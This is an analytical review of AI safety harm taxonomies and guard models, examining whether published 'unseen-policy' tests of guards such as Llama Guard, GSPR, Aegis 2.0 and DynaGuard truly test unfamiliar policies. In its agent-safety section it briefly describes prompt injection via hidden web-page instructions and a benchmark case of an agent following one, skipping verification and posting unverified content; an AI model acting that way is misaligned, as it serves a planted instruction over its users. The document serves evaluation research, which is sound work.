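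Comparisons of these policies found far less agreement than the MLCommons appendix did. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) covers eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers read them line by line and sorted every risk they found into a four-level hierarchy with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories.

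Only four of the 45 mid-level categories appear in all 13 sets of company documents: unauthorised privacy violations, types of sensitive data, harassment, and other unlawful or criminal activities. The first two cover a single concern, since one lists what someone might do with private data and the other lists the kinds of data. Three more appear in all sets but one, including child sexual abuse content, which Baidu's user agreement doesn't mention.

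Companies that share a harm category often include different behaviors in it. The researchers collected eleven forms of harassment, among them bullying, threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), but no company named more than six. Two guard models trained to enforce "harassment" under two such policies could flag quite different content.

The total of 314 overstates the variety, however. It includes 72 privacy risks, one for every combination of an activity and a type of data, and 60 combinations of a discriminatory activity and a protected characteristic. Without these 132 combinations, 182 risks remain.

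Klyman's study covers more companies, using the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. He found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's listed 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi listed six. The most common prohibitions were on misinformation and harassment, which appeared in 26 policies each. Only 21 policies explicitly prohibited content that harms or sexually abuses children, and only seven mentioned weapons.

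The benchmark builders have different priorities. AILuminate has a separate category for indiscriminate weapons but none for misinformation, although it covers a few kinds of false statement under other headings, such as defamation. A guard trained only on the MLCommons categories would therefore have less exposure to a general policy against misinformation than someone who had read the companies' terms of service.

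Klyman also measured the similarity of each pair of policies as the share of the 127 uses that either both policies prohibited or neither did. Some pairs scored above 0.9, while Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against the policies of each of six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service offers.

High scores are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because the measure counts two policies as agreeing on any use that neither lists. Together's policy listed seven prohibited uses and the Technology Innovation Institute's listed six. Even if the two lists had nothing in common, the policies would differ on only 13 uses and agree on the other 114, for a score of 0.90. Low scores are more informative when both policies are long. Anthropic's policy listed 69 uses and Cohere's listed 46, so the pair could have scored as high as 0.82. A score below 0.6 means that at least 51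 uses appeared in only one of the two policies.

Both studies use strict matching, whereas the MLCommons appendix matches loosely. Klyman gave two policies the same code only if they used nearly identical language. But all 30 policies prohibit illegal content in general, so a company that never mentions child abuse or fraud has still prohibited them. Counting explicit mentions therefore overstates how much companies disagree about what is unacceptable, while loose matching understates it. Explicit mentions may matter more for a policy-conditioned guard, because "no illegal content" is a very short definition that leaves many gaps.

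Both studies describe company policies as of 2024, and companies change these policies often. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses, and the AIR study counted OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 policies separately because they differed so much. The findings are good evidence that companies with similar products can write very different rules, but they can't show which uses a particular company forbids now.

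### Do the test prompts cover the same ground?

Another way to compare taxonomies is to compare the prompts instead of the category names. Bennion and colleagues did this with five open datasets: Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and a privacy-focused set from the company Gretel. They used an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compressed the lists to two dimensions and used an algorithm to sort the points into clusters.

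They settled on six clusters. To measure how well separated clusters are, they used the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance a from the other points in its own cluster with its average distance b from those in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 for compact, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The best practical configuration averaged 0.470. A point with that score is nearly twice as far from the neighbouring cluster as from its own, so the clusters are real but the boundaries between them are unclear.

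The researchers then showed GPT-4 four prompts from each cluster and asked it to choose a label from the Aegis 2.0 categories, or "Other" if none fitted. It never chose "Other". The labels included hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. Prompts from the five datasets fell unevenly across the clusters, with Gretel's concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm.

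This result suggests, but doesn't prove, that five teams' harms all fit into one team's taxonomy. GPT-4 labelled clusters rather than individual prompts, so it had only six opportunities to choose "Other", though the researchers repeated the labelling to check that the results were stable. A small group of unusual prompts would be absorbed into the nearest large cluster. The number of clusters also wasn't fully independent of Aegis. One criterion gave five and another gave six, and the researchers chose six partly because the Aegis taxonomy had led them to expect more clusters. They also note that compressing the data loses information and that they used a looser statistical threshold than usual.

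The method also compares topics rather than rules, which matters more for an unseen-policy test. A request for a bank-robbery scene in a novel and a request for a plan to rob a bank may land in the same cluster, even though AILuminate permits the first and prohibits the second. The study supports the view that popular datasets cover the same subjects, but it doesn't show whether their builders would give the same prompt the same label.

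Models' scores also suggest that safety benchmarks overlap in what they measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score.

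Shared categories are only one possible reason. A model that refuses nearly everything will do well on any two benchmarks of harmful requests, even if they share no topics. The researchers also tested models that answer users, rather than guards that apply a written policy. Their result is a good reason to doubt that eight benchmark scores are independent evidence, but it is a weaker basis for judging whether the benchmarks' definitions agree.

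### Why the lists resemble one another

The law explains much of the resemblance. MLCommons prioritised harms that are widely and internationally recognised as illegal, and used the word "crimes" in three category names. More than 40 of the 127 uses in Klyman's study concern potentially illegal content. Murder and fraud are crimes almost everywhere, so teams that start from the law will include them.

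National law can also make taxonomies differ. Baidu's and DeepSeek's policies forbid "subverting state power" and damaging state interests, in wording that Klyman traces to Chinese regulations. In the AIR comparison, four mid-level categories, including disruption of social order and offensive language, appeared only in these two companies' policies.

Taxonomy writers also read one another's work. Before writing its v0.5 list, the MLCommons group reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, 50 safety datasets, 50 papers and ten sets of community guidelines from technology companies. A list compiled this way will resemble its predecessors even if the group adds its own ideas, and later teams review it in turn.

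The same people often work on more than one taxonomy. MLCommons names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the organisations whose staff contributed to its working group. Shaona Ghosh of NVIDIA is first author of both the Aegis and AILuminate papers, and Klyman co-wrote the v0.5 paper, which includes his list of prohibited uses in its comparison. Some of the resemblance comes from copying, which saves work. Developers had applied Meta's Llama 2 licence, including its usage policy, to more than 3,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Developers also reuse each other's training datasets, along with their categories.

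MLCommons wants its taxonomy to become a standard. Ghosh and colleagues list an international standard for a set of hazards as their first objective and wide adoption as their second. The consortium has extended the benchmark to French and Chinese, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) presents the French version as a step towards a global standard. MLCommons has also added tests, in the same twelve categories, for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

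### The case for a common taxonomy

The strongest benefit of standardisation is that it makes safety results comparable. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) report in *HELM Safety* that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but developers and evaluators had used only 12 of them on the leading models by March 2024, and each company reported its own narrow selection. If one company reports a score for "toxicity" and another for "harmful content", a buyer can't tell which product is safer. Kaiyom and colleagues therefore ran 24 models on the same five benchmarks, which cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

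The other main benefit of a shared list is coverage, because a team that writes its own from scratch can easily forget something. The AIR paper found that no company policy mentioned harm to workers, such as undue surveillance, although a 2023 White House executive order (since revoked) did. A shared list makes such omissions visible. It also gives a small organisation a reasonable starting point and lets annotators in different places work from the same instructions.

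Sharing a list of categories doesn't by itself make benchmark scores comparable, even if two benchmarks adopt all twelve AILuminate definitions. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that familiar measures such as accuracy, F1 and "safety score" often hide differences in who judges the answers, what counts as a success and how the results are combined.

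A common list may also lead people to neglect whatever is missing from it. Solanke observes that the best-known benchmarks cluster around established risks, leaving newer and more specialised ones to cover several risks that matter in deployment. But longer lists aren't always better. The AIR researchers describe some prohibitions that Chinese regulators require as censorship, and a global standard covering every government's concerns would have to include them.

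Standard categories make results easier to compare, but as more developers train on them, tests built on those categories become less useful for measuring how a guard would handle a rule outside the standard.

### Are agent-safety categories converging too?

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, can cause harm without writing anything harmful. Lists for chat content don't cover this well, and researchers have been developing others. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks published since 2023 and sorts the risks into ten categories drawn from earlier surveys. One category, direct misuse, includes familiar subjects such as fraud and weapons. Others have no counterpart in AILuminate, for example malicious instructions hidden in a web page, mistakes in using tools, and loss of safety instructions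 when an agent condenses its memory.

The benchmarks cover many of the same risks but measure them very differently. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks tested three different kinds of risk, and a comparison this small could miss moderate agreement.

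Some of the new taxonomies also have a different structure. *ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) labels each unsafe sequence of actions by the source of the risk (8 categories), what the agent did wrong (14) and the resulting harm (10). In one of its examples, an agent encounters a hidden instruction, skips a verification step and posts an unverified summary of social-media content to a chat channel. A chat taxonomy could describe only the summary, which might fit none of its categories.

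*ATBench* lists many of the same kinds of harm as the chat taxonomies, including privacy, financial and physical harm, but its categories for sources and failures are different. For now, a policy about how an agent must behave is therefore more likely to fall outside a guard's training data than another policy about what a chatbot may write. That advantage may shrink as developers begin to train guards on the agent benchmarks.

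## What published unseen-policy tests share with their training data

Developers often test their guard on someone else's dataset to support a claim that it adapts to new policies. How much of the test is new to the guard depends on what it was trained on, so each claim needs its own comparison of training and test data.

### Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation data

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta made one of the earliest claims of this kind in *Llama Guard*. They took prompts that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, generated responses with a Llama model, and had Meta's red team, whose job is to provoke harmful output, label the results under six categories. They used three quarters of the 13,997 labelled prompt-response pairs for training. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 of the prompts, and suicide and self-harm for only 89.

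The researchers then tested Llama Guard on 1,680 examples that OpenAI had labelled under its moderation categories. The two sets of categories mostly overlapped, since both covered hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, but Llama Guard's had no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content involving minors.

Unusually, Inan and colleagues also ran the guard without adapting it to OpenAI's policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

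| System | Score on OpenAI's test set |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, no adaptation | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories in the prompt | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with category descriptions and examples | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's own moderation API | 0.856 |

Llama Guard's 0.837 is close to a measured policy-blind baseline, and supplying OpenAI's categories raised it by only 0.010, to 0.847. Llama Guard hardly needed OpenAI's policy to do well, so the closeness of 0.847 to OpenAI's 0.856 does not on its own show that it learned the policy from the prompt. The further gain from adding two to four examples per category is better evidence that it used its prompt.

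The training method encouraged Llama Guard to use the category list in the prompt. For some training items, the researchers deleted every violated category from the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe". This trains a guard to ignore known categories when they are missing from the list, which is a narrower skill than applying a category it has never seen.

Inan and colleagues also fine-tuned both Llama Guard and the ordinary Llama 2 model on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with toxicity labels. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the ToxicChat training data to match Llama 2 trained on all of it. They present this as a sign of Llama Guard's adaptability, but it also suggests that its original harm policy has a lot in common with ToxicChat's.

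In the model card for a later version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta acknowledges that a guard should do better on a test whose policy resembles its own, and concludes from this that the industry needs a standard taxonomy.

### GSPR: 167 policies in training, four taxonomies in the test

A more ambitious approach is to train one guard on many taxonomies and test it on others. *GSPR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a guard on 19 taxonomies with 167 policies. Each "policy" is a single category with its description, so the number is smaller than it may sound.

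Five general safety datasets supply 80 of these categories: Aegis (23), SafeRLHF (19), BeaverTails (14), WildGuard (14) and OR-Bench (10). Another 91 come from GuardSet-X and cover education and the human-resources rules of eleven technology companies. These counts add up to 171, slightly more than the paper's total. GuardSet-X also supplies about a third of the roughly 49,000 training items, so GSPR was trained on many rules that aren't in a typical harm taxonomy.

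Li and colleagues trained the guard on 1,383 explanations written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then used reinforcement learning, in which an answer in the right format earned 0.55 points for the correct safe/unsafe label and 0.45 for the correct category. Each prompt contained a random selection of categories from the relevant taxonomy, always including the violated category.

GSPR's training never relabeled an unsafe item as safe because its category was missing from the list, as Llama Guard's sometimes did. GSPR needed the list to name the right category, but it could learn most safe/unsafe labels without using it.

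#### How new were the four test taxonomies?

The "out-of-domain" test used OpenAI's moderation data, HEx-PHI, T2T Synthetic Safety Bench and Do-Not-Answer. OpenAI's five main categories are sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, and Aegis has a counterpart to each. T2T's three categories are sex-related crimes, violent crimes, and suicide and self-harm. Aegis covers these too, although its sexual category is broader than sex crimes.

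HEx-PHI looks more distinctive because it is based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. The full benchmark has 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories, of which Li and colleagues used 290 in ten categories. The table below compares all eleven categories with those of BeaverTails, one of GSPR's training datasets. A "close" match covers nearly the same subject, and a "partial" match is broader, narrower or split between categories.

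| HEx-PHI category | Nearest BeaverTails categories | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse content | Child abuse | close |
| Adult content | Sexually explicit and adult content | close |
| Privacy violation activity | Privacy violation | close |
| Illegal activity | Financial and property crime; terrorism and organised crime; drugs and weapons | partial |
| Hate, harassment and violence | Hate speech and offensive language; violence and incitement | partial |
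| Physical harm | Self-harm; violence and incitement | partial |
| Economic harm | Financial and property crime | partial |
| Fraud and deception | Financial and property crime | partial |
| Political campaigning | Controversial topics and politics | partial |
| Malware | none | none |
| Tailored financial advice | none | none |

Nine of the eleven HEx-PHI categories have at least a partial counterpart in BeaverTails, and two have none. But BeaverTails was only one of GSPR's sources. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, found malware and unauthorised advice in the WildGuard data, which Li and colleagues also used to train GSPR. So probably no HEx-PHI category covers a subject entirely absent from GSPR's training data. Tailored financial advice comes closest to being new, because much of the advice that category forbids would be lawful and useful elsewhere.

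When categories match only partly, the same prompt can get different labels. For example, a request for a campaign speech aimed at young voters might violate HEx-PHI's rule but be acceptable under BeaverTails. The results suggest such cases were rare, though. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the HEx-PHI prompts but named the right category for only 7.2% of them, so it could recognise nearly all of this content as harmful without using HEx-PHI's list of categories.

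#### What the scores add

Li and colleagues built GSPR on two general-purpose models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and also tested both models before any of this training. They compared GSPR with RSafe, an earlier method, which they applied to the same training data with one fixed list of policies in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Model | Familiar taxonomies: safe/unsafe | Familiar taxonomies: category | Unseen taxonomies: safe/unsafe | Unseen taxonomies: category |
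|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 78.6 | 1.8 | 91.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 78.3 | 42.0 | 86.9 | 54.5 |
| GSPR on Qwen2.5-7B | 85.7 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 83.9 | 72.1 | 92.7 | 76.5 |
| RSafe on Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 21.7 | 91.8 | 18.5 |
| GSPR on Qwen3-8B | 86.4 | 77.9 | 93.1 | 79.9 |

GSPR did better on the unseen taxonomies than on the familiar ones, but every other model's safe/unsafe score rose too, because the unseen tests were easier. Li and colleagues emphasise that GSPR improved on Qwen2.5 by six points. The newer Qwen3 already scored 92.7% without GSPR's training, which added only 0.4 points. RSafe, which uses fixed policies, came within 1.4 points of GSPR.

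Two of the four test sets are also poor measures of accuracy. HEx-PHI contains no safe items, so it can measure only recall. The Do-Not-Answer test has 854 safe responses and 85 unsafe ones, so a guard that always answers "safe" scores 90.9%. GSPR on Qwen3 scored 92.3%, with an F1 of 47%. On OpenAI's data, which contains plenty of safe and unsafe items, it scored 83.3%, worse than Qwen3 before training (85.3%) and Llama Guard 3 (89.8%).

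The category scores are more convincing. On HEx-PHI, GSPR's training raised category accuracy from 8% to 58% with Qwen2.5 and from 42% to 53% with Qwen3. A guard can't reliably pick the right category from an unfamiliar list without using the list. *GSPR* is therefore good evidence that a guard can learn to sort harmful content under new headings, but weak evidence that it will change what it labels harmful when the policy changes, because the tests rarely required that.

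### Aegis 2.0 and categories defined at inference

Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA tested new categories one at a time rather than a whole new taxonomy. They trained their guard on Aegis 2.0, which has 12 core categories and nine finer ones. They chose the core categories from the overlap among OpenAI's moderation API, Google's Perspective API, Llama Guard and the MLCommons benchmark. At inference, they added four categories that they describe as absent from the training policy: financial advice, legal advice, medical advice, and descriptions of sexual or violent images.

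However, the nine finer categories in Aegis 2.0 include "Unauthorized Advice", and the core categories include "Sexual" and "Violence". The subjects of the new definitions therefore aren't new, although the definitions are much more detailed than those category names. The medical advice definition, for example, forbids personalised diagnosis but allows general information about treatments. Still, several of the published example violations are easy to recognise without a definition, such as one that tells people to treat a broken leg at home with the help of a YouTube video.

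The researchers also trained a version of the guard on extra data about staying on topic. That data comes from Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, who had language models write 1,080 conversations between users and chatbots with specific jobs, such as booking a dental appointment. Each chatbot has detailed instructions about what it may discuss, and some user messages try to draw it off topic. Adding these conversations improved the F1 score for all four new categories:

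| New category | Aegis 2.0 only | With topic-following data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Sexual or violent image descriptions | 0.699 | 0.772 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that topic-following data makes a guard more adaptable. This is plausible, because the chatbot's instructions vary between conversations and the guard has to consult them. But some of the improvement may come from practice with the subjects of the three advice categories, since the data's nine domains include health, banking, insurance, taxes and law. One sample instruction, for a chatbot that arranges eye exams, even prohibits diagnosing conditions or giving medical advice.

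The largest gain was for image descriptions, which none of the nine domains covers. This favours the researchers' explanation, although that category also started with the lowest score and so had the most room to improve.

A more basic problem is that the paper gives no scores for the guard without the new definitions in its prompt. The guard scored 0.895 on medical advice before the extra training, but some of that score may not have depended on the definition. In another comparison that supports this possibility, the researchers trained some versions of the guard with full category descriptions in the prompt and others with only the category names, and the descriptions didn't consistently help. They suspect that the underlying Llama model had already learned enough to interpret each hazard from its name.

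Sreedhar and colleagues tested their own data more strictly in one respect, by keeping whole domains out of training. After training without any banking conversations, their model's F1 for spotting off-topic messages in that domain rose from 0.34 to 0.99. Still, the same procedure generated the training and test conversations, and banking is close to insurance and taxes. The researchers also found their synthetic distractions rather simple, and every model did worse on distractions written by people.

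### DynaGuard: different rules of the same kind

DynaBench, the dataset behind the DynaGuard models, is the clearest attempt to avoid harm taxonomies. Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. Typical rules are "Do not give discounts" and a requirement to send customers with large budgets to the sales team. The researchers combined and reworded the rules to produce 40,000 training policies and had language models write conversations that followed or broke them.

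The test set of 543 conversations was built separately from the training data, with much more human work. Its policies are longer, with a median of ten rules compared with four in training. No individual rule appears in both sets.

Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 13.1% on this test, which Hoover and colleagues present as a failure to handle user-defined rules. The prompt may have contributed to the low score. It kept Llama Guard's fourteen standard categories and added a fifteenth, "Policy Violations", with the entire policy pasted underneath. Llama Guard was trained on short descriptions of harms and had probably never seen a category like this. The score also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points over six runs.

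A guard that looks for violence and hate will find almost no violations of a rule against discounts, so the policy-blind baseline for a standard harm guard is very low on DynaBench. This makes DynaBench a demanding unseen-policy test for Llama Guard. But DynaGuard trained on thousands of business rules, so it has a different reference policy.

Hoover and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on different data and reported these F1 scores in percent:

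| Training data | WildGuard test | DynaBench test |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Four general safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| An equal mix of both | 77.2 | 66.7 |

General safety data raised the DynaBench score by less than seven points, while DynaBench's own training data raised it by almost 49. UniGuard's extra training also helped mainly on the benchmark it came from. DynaBench training may have taught the model a general skill, such as checking a long conversation against many rules. It may also have taught the model what violations of business rules tend to look like. These scores can't separate the two effects. Doing so requires tests that edit the policy, such as those in *LPG*.

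#### Are the rules disjoint in kind?

The "unseen" policies in published tests mostly cover subjects that also appear in the training data. Hoover and colleagues gave the people who wrote the training rules a list of topics that included discounts, returns, customer handoffs and medical anatomy. In describing the test set, they mention a policy that allows anatomical terms in a medical setting and a rule about connecting a customer to a human agent after the fourth request.

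One rule in a published test example, "Do not share internal company policies", also appears word for word in the prompt that a language model used to label the training conversations. This doesn't prove that the rule was in the training set, but it shows how easily a supposedly new rule can resemble material from the training process. The paper describes no check for test rules that paraphrase training rules, which could easily happen because business chatbots need only a limited range of rules about topics such as refunds.

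The form of a rule seems to matter more than its subject. The largest DynaGuard model made errors on 1.4% of the test items about industry-specific policies, but on 53% of those where a rule required counting, 61% where a rule had several clauses, and 73% where applying the rule required factual knowledge. The guard therefore handled new industries well but often failed when a rule required an unfamiliar kind of reasoning. Some of these forms may be hard even for a guard that has been trained on them, so a high error rate alone doesn't show that a form was new.

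Hoover and colleagues also tested DynaGuard on rules they hadn't written, using IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as requirements for an answer's format. They had another model, Ministral-8B, attempt the 541 tasks and used DynaGuard to check its answers against the instructions. DynaGuard caught 157 of the 232 failures and wrongly flagged 43 of the 309 correct answers. When Ministral received DynaGuard's explanations and tried again, its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. With three other guards, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

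This result is stronger evidence of adaptation than the DynaBench score, because other researchers designed the rules for another purpose. But DynaGuard's training data included rules about style and tone, so the test rules weren't completely unlike them. The explanations also led to no improvement on instructions about JSON, a data format.

The WildGuard column in the table above shows that DynaBench training alone raised the score on harmful content from 41% to 68%. Hoover and colleagues say that this training data contains no harm taxonomy. Some of its rules touch on sensitive topics such as warfare, but the training covered the test's categories far less directly than in *GSPR* or *AEGIS2.0*, so the 27-point gain is harder to explain by familiarity with those categories. The base model's pretraining had surely covered violence and hate, and practice with rules may have helped it use that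 knowledge.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and an internal test

OpenAI's main published test gives the model several policies at once. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, an answer counts as right only if it matches the correct labels for every policy. These are the results for both sizes of the guard and of gpt-oss, the model behind it:

| Size | gpt-oss | gpt-oss-safeguard |
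|---|---|---|
| Larger (120b) | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Smaller (20b) | 32.1% | 43.6% |

OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner did best, with 52.2%, while gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because a guard must judge every policy correctly for its answer to count. A guard that judged each of five policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 59% of the time. The rule also makes success harder for a guard that only separates generally harmful content from generally harmless content, because it can't give different answers for different policies. If many items violate some of the policies and not others, this test measures policy use better than one with a single safe/unsafe label.

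The fairest comparison is between gpt-oss-safeguard and the gpt-oss models that OpenAI started from. The extra training raised scores on OpenAI's policies by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one. But the test is internal, so outsiders can't label its items under another policy or check how closely its policies resemble those in the training data. A school or a bank therefore can't tell from these scores how well the guard would apply rules unlike OpenAI's.

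OpenAI also tested the models on two public datasets, ToxicChat and the moderation data it had released in 2022. The Llama Guard, GSPR and Aegis 2.0 papers use the 2022 data as an outside test, but it is hardly one for OpenAI's own guard, since OpenAI wrote the policy behind the data.

### How prompts and labels travel between datasets

Two datasets with different names and categories can still contain the same prompts. Safety researchers often start with someone else's collection, write new responses and add their own labels:

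| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's training data | Anthropic's harmlessness data | Meta's red team |
| BeaverTails | Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, extended | Human annotators |
| Aegis 2.0 | HH-RLHF, Do-Not-Answer and two other collections | Human annotators and three language models |
| WildGuardMix | Mostly GPT-4 | Mostly GPT-4 |

Anthropic's two entries in this table are related collections from 2022. Suppose that one of their prompts, asking how to steal a car, appears in both BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0. BeaverTails might label it as property crime and Aegis 2.0 as criminal planning. A guard trained on one dataset and tested on the other would then be tested on a prompt from its training data under a new category name. The correct safe/unsafe label would probably also be the same, since Ghosh and colleagues describe the BeaverTails taxonomy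 as broadly aligned with their Aegis 2.0 taxonomy.

Ghosh and colleagues list Do-Not-Answer among the sources for Aegis 2.0, which creates a more direct risk of overlap. Anyone who trains a guard on Aegis 2.0 and tests it on Do-Not-Answer should first check for shared prompts. Liu and colleagues, for instance, use both datasets. The problem may not affect GSPR, because Li and colleagues cite the first version of Aegis.

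Judgements about what is harmful can also pass from one dataset to another. The human annotators for Aegis 2.0 labelled whole conversations, so Ghosh and colleagues labelled the responses separately by majority vote of a "jury" of three language models. They chose the combination of models and instructions whose labels on 2,000 examples agreed most closely with those of the WildGuard model.

The researchers later tested their guard on WildGuard's test set and called it out-of-domain. The test prompts may well have been new to the guard, but its training labels had been chosen partly for their agreement with WildGuard. In one version of the guard, the jury's labels raised F1 on WildGuard's responses from 0.51 to 0.75. Much of that gain probably came from correcting the whole-conversation labels, which marked a polite refusal as unsafe if the user's request was unsafe. Agreement with WildGuard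 may account for some of the rest, which comparing category lists would not reveal.

### What outsiders cannot check

These comparisons are possible only because some developers describe their data in detail. Ghosh and colleagues point out that Meta and Google trained Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on closed datasets. Inan and colleagues published the source of their prompts and the number in each category, which is enough to compare the subjects covered. But they didn't release the labelled items, so nobody outside Meta can search them for test prompts or calculate how often Meta's annotators would disagree with a new policy.

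Open safety data solves only part of the problem, because guards start from general-purpose models whose pretraining data is usually secret. Qwen3 scored 92.7% on GSPR's unseen taxonomies before Li and colleagues trained it. That score alone is not enough to tell whether Qwen3 had learned about harmful content in general, had been trained by its developers on similar safety data, or had seen some of the test items. It could have seen test items because OpenAI's moderation data had been public for years.

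Even when a guard's training data is secret, anyone who can run the guard can test it on the same items with its default policy and then with the new one, as Inan and colleagues did in 2023. If the two scores are nearly equal, the test offers little evidence that the guard can apply a new policy, whatever it was trained on.

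## How guard models score on familiar and unfamiliar policies

If guard models mainly apply the categories they learned in training, they should score lower the more a test policy differs from those categories. Several studies have tested the same guards on familiar and unfamiliar policies, and scores are usually lower on the unfamiliar ones. But the tests also differ in subject, difficulty and the share of unsafe messages, so the unfamiliar policy is only one possible cause of the lower scores.

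### Five guards and their base models

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, treating the MLCommons taxonomy as the familiar policy and a financial-services policy as the unfamiliar one. The financial policy has eight categories, including market misconduct, disclosure of confidential information, and "financial services impartiality", which covers investment advice. For each test, the researchers replaced the category definitions in the guard's prompt with those from that test's policy.

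They paired each of five guards with its base model, the general-purpose chat model from which the developer had trained it. Both models in a pair judge the same messages under the same policy, so if the financial messages are simply harder, the base model should do worse on them too. Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its tables, and the table below uses the latter:

| Model | Recall, Aegis 2.0 (familiar) | Recall, finance (unfamiliar) | F1, Aegis 2.0 | F1, finance |
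|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Its base, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Its base, Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Its base, Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Its base, Granite 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
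| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Its base, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Llama Guard 3 8B lost 12 points of F1 on the financial policy, while its base model lost two. Liu and colleagues conclude that guards overfit to their training policies and that generic models consistently beat them on unseen ones, but their tables support a weaker claim. Granite Guardian's F1 fell by only two points, and the smallest Llama Guard beat its base model on the financial test. When the models had to name the violated category, the guards beat their base models on that test in four of the five pairs. Llama Guard 3 8B's category F1 rose from 0.51 on Aegis 2.0 to 0.53 on the financial test.

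Some of the changes in F1 probably reflect a smaller share of unsafe messages in the financial test. Llama 3.2 1B, which flags nearly everything, lost 18 points of F1 with no change in recall. That loss was bigger than those of four of the five guards.

Recall doesn't depend on that share, and every guard lost more recall than its base model did. The difference was small for Llama Guard 3 8B (11 points against 7) and larger for ShieldGemma 2B (34 against 20). These recall losses are better evidence than the F1 scores are that training a model as a guard narrows what it flags.

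These results don't show that the guards are tied to their old policies, because most were also less likely than their base models to flag anything. Llama Guard 3 8B missed a third of the violations even on Aegis 2.0. A guard with a high threshold for flagging will miss subtle violations first, whatever the policy. ShieldGemma 2B caught under half of the financial violations but had almost no false positives, so a lower threshold might have caught many of the violations it missed.

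The labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar" are approximate. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on the MLCommons categories, but Google trained ShieldGemma on its own shorter list, and IBM based Granite Guardian on its own catalogue of risks. The financial policy includes defamation, personal information and "social media headline risk" (violence, weapons, drugs and self-harm), all of which have counterparts in MLCommons.

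### Missed violations by category

Liu and colleagues broke down the scores by category for seven models: four of the guards, Llama 3.1 8B, and two guards they trained themselves. On Do-Not-Answer, the models missed an average of 3% of the requests about illegal activity but 75% of those in the category "misleading information". Liu and colleagues observe that the guards do worst on the categories that differ most from the MLCommons categories.

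The table shows the percentage of violations missed in each category. The "counterpart" column is a judgement based on the category names and short descriptions. The last column is the guard's miss rate minus the base model's.

| Do-Not-Answer category | MLCommons counterpart | Average of seven models | Llama Guard 3 8B | Its base model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading information | none | 75 | 92 | 61 | 31 |
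| Leaks of organisations' sensitive information | partial | 70 | 87 | 46 | 41 |
| Treating the chatbot as human | none | 67 | 78 | 46 | 32 |
| Harmful misinformation | partial | 61 | 83 | 37 | 46 |
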